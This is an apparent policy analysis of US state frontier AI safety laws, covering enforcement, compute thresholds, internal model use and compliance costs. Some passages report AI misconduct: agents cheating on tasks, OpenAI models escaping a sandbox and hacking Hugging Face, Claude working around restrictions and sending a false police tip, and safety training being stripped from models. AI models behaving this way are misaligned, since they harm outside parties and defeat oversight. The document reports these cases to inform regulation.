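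California's regulators also have limited power to make frameworks more specific. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general write rules, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the Legislature removed this power and had the Department of Technology recommend changes instead. Lawmakers would have to pass another act to prohibit phrases such as "may consider" in frameworks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's regulators have rulemaking authority, though mainly over reporting and publication.

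With so little inspection, detecting violations depends heavily on employees who see a company break its promises. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed which employees the law protects. The final clause covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who learned that colleagues had skipped a test might not qualify.

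That engineer would still have some protection, because a general California law covers employees who report suspected violations to the government. The narrow definition matters most when an employee sees a danger that breaks no rule, which could be common because the act requires no particular level of safety.

SB 53's whistleblower clause requires more than most companies had promised. Eight of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored 10% or less on encouraging staff to speak up. OpenAI's framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not promise to protect people from retaliation. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against the employees it covers and makes large developers provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. This is one of the few parts of the act that probably required some companies to change their conduct, but employees may still be afraid to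 use a reporting channel. The Future of Life Institute rated Meta's written policy as reasonable but found that Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticize the company.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outsiders have examined Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) more closely than they can most company documents. In the August report, Anthropic argued that misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

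Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is a serious weakness, since limited ability offers less protection as models become more capable. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had followed its own framework could easily miss this weakness, because a company can carry out every assessment it promised using methods that would not reveal the danger.

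In the review, Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report. These led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Auditors under the Illinois act will see the unredacted version.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have removed passages from the review or stopped its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments. Anthropic gave METR extensive unpublished data for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The company could still remove confidential information, but METR could disclose any removals.

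This second review again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic had updated its threshold for such automation in the same risk report. If experts with extensive access cannot settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, a state attorney general would struggle to prove in court that it had.

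Little of the credit for these reviews belongs to SB 53, which does not require them. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published an earlier assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, with a METR review two months before the act took effect. They described it as practice for obligations that Anthropic might set itself. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally, which METR reported in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Developers may have agreed to outside scrutiny partly because they expected stricter laws, but they may equally have wanted to find their own mistakes or win customers' trust.

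### How the models behave

Testing finished models avoids some of the problems with judging companies by their documents. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. The table shows these results alongside the two assessments of the companies' policies.

| Developer | Framework score, 2025 | Safety index grade, July 2026 | Runs in which the model cheated, December 2026 |
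|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 33% | C | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Google | 20% | C | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) and 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | 16% | F | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

The two developers with the best frameworks also had the models that cheated least. This is weak evidence that better frameworks go with less cheating, because the comparison covers only four companies, and a company with money and skilled staff may both write better frameworks and build models that cheat less. The two Google models differ by almost 55 percentage points, more than the gap between OpenAI's model and Grok, so a company's framework is a poor guide to how any one of its models will behave.

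These results do not show that any developer broke the law. None of the state acts limits how often a model may cheat, and an agent that cheats on an ordinary task is far from causing a catastrophe. Gemini 3.8 Flash may also have used too little computing power to count as a frontier model. The tracker shows that models can behave very differently even when their developers are subject to the same disclosure rules. It cannot show whether those rules reduced cheating, because Gray Swan has no comparable results from before they took effect.

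### New York City's hiring law

New York City's law on hiring software takes a similar approach and has a longer record. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that screen candidates with automated tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for racial and sex bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use such a tool. Like the state AI acts, the law sets no standard the tools must meet.

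Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit results from only 18 employers, or 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because it applies only to tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An employer that posted nothing might have no such tool, might have decided that its tool did not count, or might be ignoring the law.

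Almost all the audits that employers published showed ratios above 0.8, the threshold below which a common rule of thumb suggests possible discrimination. (If a tool advances 50% of men and 42% of women, the ratio is 0.84.) The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result had good reason to stop using the tool or to decide that the law did not apply, so the published audits probably overrepresent good results.

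The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement of the law in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The city's consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they do not know exists, and the city's hotline misdirected three quarters of the auditors' calls about the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

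New York's law on employers' use of algorithms is the clearest case among such laws of compliance in form only, but AI developers differ from those employers in ways that should make enforcement easier. A regulator can watch a handful of large developers much more closely than thousands of employers, and journalists and researchers already do. The state acts also use numerical thresholds to define who is covered, instead of leaving employers to interpret a phrase. However, one of those thresholds is the amount of computing used in training, which outsiders usually cannot measure. And if California waits for complaints, it will depend on a small group of employees to make them.

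### What disclosure can achieve

Supporters of the current laws think disclosure is worthwhile even before anyone can show that it makes models safer. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the acts in California, New York and Illinois, and calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* argues that even writing existing practices into law helps, because rivals must now follow them and courts have a duty of care to evaluate.

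The laws also attach penalties to statements that previously carried none. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests, it risked only criticism, although its framework had committed it to sharing test results. Under SB 53, a large developer would now risk a fine for the same lapse, or for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The threat is strongest for specific statements, such as a claim to have run a particular test, because a general statement that a company takes risks seriously is almost impossible to disprove.

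Published frameworks also let outsiders compare companies. Stelling and colleagues used them to show that a developer would triple the median score by copying what its competitors had already promised, which makes it harder for any company to dismiss those measures as impractical. Akerman likens the Illinois act to American securities law, under which companies must disclose their finances and investors decide what to buy. Disclosure is a weaker safeguard for AI, because investors who ignore a warning lose their own money, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never chose to use it.

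There is fairly good evidence that the laws changed developers' safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, though it judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Anthropic also referred to compliance in the name of its new document. Some of the change might have happened anyway, since all five companies had published frameworks before the state acts existed.

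No comparable evidence shows that conduct became safer, because nearly every large American developer came under SB 53 on the same day. The institute's grades allow a rough comparison with Chinese developers, which the act is less likely to bind. Between the institute's winter 2025 index, published just before the act took effect, and its summer 2026 index, one of the five American developers improved, two got worse and two stayed the same. Two of the three Chinese developers got worse and one stayed the same. With so few companies, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. The institute also added indicators on safety incidents and military use to the newer index, so some grades may have changed for reasons unrelated to the law.

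## AI developers and activities that the floors do not reach

Serious risk can come from four sources outside the American acts: models trained with too little computing power to be covered, developers in other countries, models that a company uses only internally, and firms that modify someone else's model. But the risk from each may have existed before the acts, in which case it is not leakage.

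### Models below the compute threshold

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on how the company trains its models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that people tend to overestimate the computing behind the company's models and that many used far fewer than 10^26 operations, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

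In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out that McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. California's SB 53 counts operations the same way, so a model below 10^26 on Anthropic's count is probably below the legal threshold too. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported estimates that only a few models exceeded the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other leading developers to cross it soon. More than a year later, most new Claude models were still below it.

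Anthropic is still a large frontier developer if even one of its models is trained with more than 10^26 operations. But the acts' main duties concern frontier models, so they do not require Anthropic to publish a risk summary for a Claude model below that threshold. Whether the public gets one depends on Anthropic's choice, as it did before the acts.

The company's strongest models may well exceed the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought the word "most" allowed for that, and supposed that Fable 5.0 might have needed 3 × 10^26 operations. Nesov also guessed that better methods had since cut the computing needed for a given ability to about a third. If both guesses are right, a developer could now match Fable 5.0 with about 10^26 operations. Another improvement of the same size would reduce that to 3.3 × 10^25, below the American threshold but still above the European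 one.

Spending has the opposite effect. The computing used to train frontier models has doubled roughly every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so a growing number of models cross any fixed threshold. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimate that about 30 public models exceeded 10^25 operations in April 2025 and two exceeded 10^26. Their median forecasts for the end of 2028 were 165 and 81. These forecasts rest on outsiders' estimates of training compute, so they are too high if outsiders usually overestimate it, as McCandlish says they do for Anthropic.

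Nothing suggests that Anthropic kept its models small to escape the acts. Kaplan credits better algorithms, which save a company money with or without a law, and a developer that already has a safety framework gains little by keeping one more model out of it. Developers dodging the threshold would also tend to stop just below it, but McCandlish described many models as far below. Outsiders cannot test this properly, because developers seldom publish the figures and no government has an independent way to verify them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that regulators cannot tell whether a company has got around a threshold by splitting up a training run or by distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

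### Alternatives to the threshold

Compute thresholds became popular because they are convenient. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a developer can work out before training whether the rule will apply, and that officials can demand a risk assessment before the run starts. The paper also predicts that only a few companies will be capable of frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. That prediction looks weaker if a company can advance the frontier with a run below the threshold.

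California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definitions in SB 53, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The criteria in the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* favor definitions that developers can apply early and simply, and that outsiders can verify. The table compares the main options on two of these criteria and lists what each would miss.

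| Basis for coverage | Known before training? | Can outsiders verify it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly | Not at present | Misses efficient models |
| Revenue | Yes | Usually, from accounts | Misses dangerous models from small companies |
| Spending on AI | Roughly | Only with access to accounts | Misses cheap models |
| Measured ability | No | Yes, if they can test the model | Misses abilities that the tests do not bring out |
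| Company-wide duties | Yes, once the company qualifies | Depends on the qualifying test | Misses newcomers and burdens harmless models |

Defining covered models by measured ability comes closest to what legislators care about. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This cutoff rises as the best systems improve, and it would cover open-weight models that trail by only a few months. But a developer may not know whether its model qualifies until it has trained and tested it, so a rule using this definition could not easily govern training.

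Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers this an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks to using it as a limit, because it doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. Under a limit on loss alone, the weaker OpenAI model would have counted as the more dangerous one. Such a limit could also encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Kaplan would instead combine tests of a finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and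 a measure of how much AI contributes to building its successors.

A model's ability also depends on how much computing power a customer uses to run it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), existing regimes attach duties to training compute, but none attaches duties to the compute used to run a model. The paper still favors training compute as a first screen, which is reasonable if a second test then measures what the model can do.

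Company-wide duties would be the simplest way to cover the case that Anthropic disclosed. A developer that qualified, by revenue or by having trained one very large model, would have duties for every capable model it trained or used, however efficient. A small company with a dangerous model would still be exempt unless the law added a test of model capability.

The simplest way to cover more developers would be to lower the threshold, and a federal bill in circulation would set one at 10^25 operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser in the Trump administration, attributed the bill to Anthropic and warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he put the leading models at around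 10^27 operations, 100 times the proposed threshold. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a tenth of Sacks's figure, so the gap between the leaders and the smaller developers is smaller than his comparison implies.

### Chinese and open-weight developers

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, sees a threat in open-weight models, many of them Chinese, that trail the leading closed models by only months. The warning also serves OpenAI, since Lehane concluded that defenders will need "really superior models". Still, a short lag matters for policy because it limits the time that defenders gain when a developer withholds a dangerous model, as in Commey's model of delay. If a safety floor held back American models for longer than the lag, an open-weight model could also become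 the most capable one available.

Kumar and Manning note that neither American nor European rules would apply to models that companies train and offer only elsewhere. A company in China that sells only there, for example, does not have to comply with SB 53. A Chinese company could fall under the state acts if it did enough business in America and trained a large enough model. But a state attorney general would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no assets in America, and downloaded weights are even harder to control.

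Even so, developers outside American law sometimes take safety precautions. Although no American floor required it, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training data before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

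The precaution was limited. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement. Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the company published the weights on 4 November, and that by early December the model led all open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anyone with the weights can now try to teach the model what Moonshot left out. The episode is good evidence against the view that uncovered developers take no care, but much weaker evidence that they take enough.

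Chinese developers also face considerable regulation, but little of it addresses the danger that someone abroad will misuse a model's published weights. Since August 2023, China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* have required providers to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. The measures mainly regulate the content a model may generate, and they exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases.

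American officials argue that much of the Chinese models' strength comes from American models. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that one US official considered distillation the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models was narrowing, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

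If the official is right, the leakage models omit a link between covered and uncovered risk. A floor that made American developers detect and block large-scale distillation of their models would also slow uncovered developers, so it would reduce total risk by more than it reduced covered risk. Without such a requirement, abilities would pass to Chinese models without the safeguards that American developers had put around them. None of the state acts specifically requires measures against distillation.

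There is little sign that safety floors caused the rise of Chinese open-weight models. Trade groups were already citing DeepSeek as an example of an uncovered developer while California was still debating SB 53. Low prices and freely available weights would attract customers anyway, and American developers have not had to make their products slower or less capable to comply. This gap in coverage looks like a limit on what a state law can achieve. A stricter law could turn it into leakage, perhaps faster than in British banking, where foreign branches replaced about a third of the lost lending.

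### Models in use inside the company

A developer can use a new model for months before anyone outside the company sees it. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's charts from December 2026 include three models it had not released, from August, September and November, and the November model scores well above Fable 5.2. OpenAI's data also include an unreleased model from November. Inside the company, such models write code and help with research, often with access to computers that hold valuable secrets.

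SB 53 does cover some of this use, through the safety framework and the confidential risk summaries that large developers send to the state. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets, according to LexBlog. But the theft of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident under the act only if it results in death or bodily injury, as the law firm O'Melveny explains.

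California's SB 53 had its first serious test in July 2026, when several OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. OpenAI had turned off the models' usual safety filters to measure how well they could hack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach because the act covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes this kind of safety evaluation. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials agreed the breach did not meet the reporting threshold.

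OpenAI disclosed the breach voluntarily, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days. Nobody knows how many escapes other companies have not disclosed. The Next Web reported that in August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for attacks on outsiders' systems. The request is evidence that OpenAI did not want to use this gap in the law to hide risky work, though it may also have advertised how powerful the company's unreleased models were.

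Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal work. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, and Claude had mostly worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Haiku models are Anthropic's smallest, so this one may also have been below the compute threshold.

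The EU AI Act's duties apply mainly to models that a company places on the European market. Recital 97 excludes a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. A model that helps to design the next commercial release might or might not qualify for this exception. European rules may therefore cover a model that an American company uses only internally less fully than SB 53 does.

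Voluntary scrutiny fills part of the gap. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organizations the kind of access that its own risk teams have. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the limits of such access. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers move faster. This concern is legitimate in a race, and it is a reason to send such evidence to a regulator in confidence.

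Rules that apply only once a model is released could in principle encourage companies to keep models in-house for longer. The present acts require so little at release that they probably have no such effect, and developers have stronger reasons to wait. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because of what it considered a critical cyber risk, and companies have always used models internally before selling them. A floor that required months of outside testing before release, however, would make customers safer but give companies an incentive to use the untested model more internally, unless the same law covered internal use.

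### Firms that modify models

According to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), a downstream firm can make a model more dangerous by improving its abilities, for example by training it further or connecting it to new tools, or by weakening the original developer's safeguards. Neither has to be deliberate. The paper cites experiments in which researchers cheaply removed a model's safety training, and others in which ordinary fine-tuning damaged it by accident. The danger is greatest when the original model is very capable or anyone can download its weights.

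The case for regulating downstream developers directly is that only they know how they have changed a model. The original developer cannot foresee every modification, and if its safeguards fail, a regulator with no authority over the downstream developer may be unable to step in. However, downstream developers range from individuals to large corporations and are spread around the world. Many know too little about the underlying model to judge its risks. Rules that suit a bank's software department could stop a student's project, and regulators could inspect only a tiny fraction of the developers covered.

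Legislators could instead make the original developer responsible for limiting what others can do with its model. This keeps the number of regulated companies small. It works best when customers reach the model through the developer's own servers, and badly when the model's weights are open. A cautious developer might also forbid useful modifications along with dangerous ones. Relying on guidance and ordinary liability would burden firms least but might leave serious risks unaddressed.

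Williams and colleagues recommend guidance for everyone, some duties on original developers to limit dangerous modification, and direct rules only for downstream firms that could still raise risk to an unacceptable level. This seems sensible, but it depends on identifying those few firms. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a firm that modifies a general-purpose model as its new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^25 operations. Removing safeguards takes far less compute, so the test misses firms that make an existing model less safe, although it covers those that build substantially new ones. A test based on what the modification does would reflect the danger better, though officials would find it harder to apply.

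In the models of Laufer and colleagues and of Tsoy, a floor on developers can lead downstream firms to do less safety work themselves. No study has yet measured whether this happens in practice. Modifying AI models was common before the laws; several of the experiments on stripping safeguards date from 2023, two years before California passed SB 53.

### Direct signs of displacement

No frontier developer has been well documented moving its offices or its training to escape one of these laws, or splitting up to stay below a revenue threshold. No company is known to have redesigned a model to keep it under 10^26 operations. If safety floors were driving AI work away, some of that movement should be visible.

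Companies have withheld AI products from the European Union, but the best-known cases concerned laws other than the AI Act. Apple announced in June 2024 that it would delay its Apple Intelligence features there, blaming the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. A month later, Axios reported that Meta would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. Meta's main complaint was about data protection. Both decisions came about a year before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. They show that large companies will give up European customers, at least for a time, when they consider the legal risk high enough.

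Kumar and Manning suggest that compute thresholds could make companies less willing to release models above them, which they give as one reason their forecasts might be too high. They give no example of a company holding back a model for this reason.

The absence of such cases is only modest evidence that floors do not displace risk. SB 53 has applied for less than a year, the New York and Illinois acts have not yet taken effect, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. A company with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue can also easily afford to comply, so few would have had reason to leave. Some displacement would be hard to detect, because a developer that decides not to offer a model in Europe, or keeps it for internal use, need not tell anyone why. Similarly, nobody could count the apps that developers never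 built after Europe's privacy law.

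## Compliance costs and competition among AI developers

Available estimates put the cost of complying with a frontier AI law far below the cost of training a frontier model. This weakens the claim that such laws protect the largest developers. It also weakens the claim that they reward careful developers, because a rule that is inexpensive to follow barely reduces the cost advantage of careless rivals.

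### What compliance costs

The most detailed cost estimate comes from The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) covers the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft, the most demanding version then under negotiation. The analysis assumes that each model would require five extra staff for at least three months of testing, an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system.

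| Training operations | Investment in the model | Documentation and quality management | Internal and outside evaluations | Total compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.36 million | €0.46 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €0.36 million | €0.62 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €0.36 million | €1.05 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

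Documentation costs the same for every model, and evaluation costs only about double when computing grows a hundredfold, so compliance costs are nearly fixed. As a share of investment, they are 19 times as large for the smallest model as for the largest.

The percentages are probably too low, because The Future Society counted the full price of the chips used to train each model as part of the investment in that model. If the same chips trained ten models, compliance would cost about 0.6% of the investment in the largest. The Future Society also assumed that every developer spends €41 million a year on staff, half of OpenAI's staff costs in 2022. If the developer of the smallest model spent a tenth of that on staff, compliance would cost about 3.5% of its investment. The estimate leaves out the cost of any delay to a release.

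Rinehart (2025), who criticizes New York's RAISE Act in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, also estimated a low compliance cost. Rinehart asked several leading language models to read the bill and estimate how many hours of work it would create for a frontier developer. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $200 an hour, the first year would cost between $214,000 and $562,000, or at most about 0.1% of $500 million in revenue.

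Asking chatbots is a weak method, and Rinehart thought the wide range showed that the real cost was unpredictable. He had called compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable" in an earlier analysis for the American Enterprise Institute. But he had no reason to understate the cost, and the bill he tested still included outside audits and a ban on unreasonably risky releases. New York's final act should take less work to comply with, while the cost of complying with the Illinois act, which requires audits, may be closer to his estimate.

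Supporters of SB 53 said companies could manage the compliance costs but gave no figure for them. According to KQED, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company had done the kind of safety work SB 53 requires while making a profit and growing fast, so other large companies could too.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), which argues for automating compliance with software, cites estimates for the EU AI Act that look much more alarming: up to 17% of the total cost of an AI system, and up to €400,000 for some systems. The 17% figure dates from 2021, before the EU had drafted its rules for general-purpose models. Both estimates concern systems that may cost far less than a frontier model. €400,000 is 17% of the cost of a €2.4 million system but 0.02% of the largest investment in the table.

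The claim about entrenchment is most plausible for small companies that build such systems. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) reports that companies in the EU spend up to $35,000 a year complying with the act, not counting certification. A start-up with $350,000 in revenue could spend a tenth of it on compliance. The American acts don't impose this burden because, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains, a company that only uses, hosts or builds on other developers' models is not a frontier developer under New York's amended law.

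### How the revenue threshold changes the argument

Suppose compliance costs a developer $1.5 million a year, close to The Future Society's figure for its largest model. That is 15% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 million, 1.5% at $100 million and 0.3% at $500 million. A floor that applied to all three would favor the largest. The $500 million threshold reverses that advantage, because the large developer pays and its smaller rivals owe very little.

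When California's Legislature raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, it protected competition less than the size of the increase suggests, because the change spared the companies in between a cost of at most 1.5% of revenue. Another increase would spare the newly exempt companies an even smaller share. The safety lost by exempting a developer does not shrink in the same way as revenue grows, because a developer with $400 million in revenue may be no less dangerous than one with $40 million.

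Revenue is also a poor measure of what a young AI company can afford. Investors may fund a billion-dollar training run before the company has sold anything, and the company would escape the fuller duties despite having the money to meet them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprints a warning about thresholds of this kind from the expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. The group said such thresholds could miss small developers of risky models while catching large companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

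The compute threshold is the main protection for small firms. Few companies can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, and those that can are also able to pay for a safety framework. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, found that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly even without regulation, because training is expensive and serving one more customer costs very little. Scarce chips, data and talent strengthen this tendency. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition among less capable models, which the American acts do not cover.

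Vipra and Korinek conclude that governments should keep the market open to new competitors and set quality standards, including for safety, because customers of a near-monopoly have little power to demand them. Concentration might reduce the pressure on developers to rush, but if much of the economy relied on one model, a single flaw could cause damage throughout it at once.

Public money could ease the trade-off between competition and coverage. If a law required every developer of a very capable model to test it, whatever the company's revenue, the state could pay for small developers' tests. At about €1 million a model, testing ten of these models a year would cost about €10 million. SB 53 takes a small step in this direction by calling for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access for researchers, but the plan depends on funding from the Legislature. New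 York instead exempts accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

### Who supported and opposed the laws

Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the committee's list of SB 53's supporters in September 2025. The list also included AI safety groups, labor unions, children's advocates and the University of California. The Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and other business associations opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups said they would oppose it unless the Legislature amended it. These three groups objected to $1 million fines for what might be paperwork errors and asked for 60 days to correct violations. They also thought quarterly summaries of internal risks were unnecessary and could expose secrets.

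Established companies seem to have been trying to keep their own costs down more than to raise their competitors' costs. The Legislature responded to opposition by dropping the audits planned from 2030 and cutting the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million, which helped large developers at least as much as small ones. If established companies had wanted the law as a barrier to competitors, their trade groups would probably have pushed for expensive duties that applied to everyone. The trade groups' complaint that the bill ignored risky small developers is some evidence the other way, since extending the bill to those developers would have further entrenched the established companies.

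Anthropic's position fits the entrenchment theory better, since it asked for more regulation than it got. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 but wanted developers to disclose more about their tests and regulators to have the power to update the rules. But it also approved of the exemption for start-ups, which a company seeking protection from start-ups would have opposed. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said in a California State Senate press release that the bill turned existing voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field".

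The two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, later split over a Massachusetts bill. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Anthropic endorsed a version with independent tests every six months, public reports on the findings and penalties that the attorney general could seek in court. OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions. In New York, Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, presented the bill as a way to stop companies from abandoning their safety plans for profit, and said that most companies would have to change little. Rinehart replied that the law had the wrong target, because getting the materials is the harder step in making a weapon.

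### The case that floors serve the leading developers

In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) points out that large American developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models threaten their sales. The argument became heated in July 2026, when US officials were considering restricting those models. Nvidia organized an open letter defending the models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 200 organizations eventually signed. Anthropic did not sign, but OpenAI and Google, whose models are mostly closed, joined within days, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

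The signatories argue that open weights let companies and universities build on advanced models without training their own or depending on one supplier. In their view, relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and hides flaws that outsiders might otherwise find. They accept that developers cannot recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace, but they think defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

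The letter addresses restrictions on open models, not disclosure laws such as SB 53, but its argument about competition applies to any floor that legislators design around closed models. A law requiring every developer to cut off dangerous users and keep safeguards up to date would cost closed developers almost nothing, because they already do both, while open developers could not comply however much they spent.

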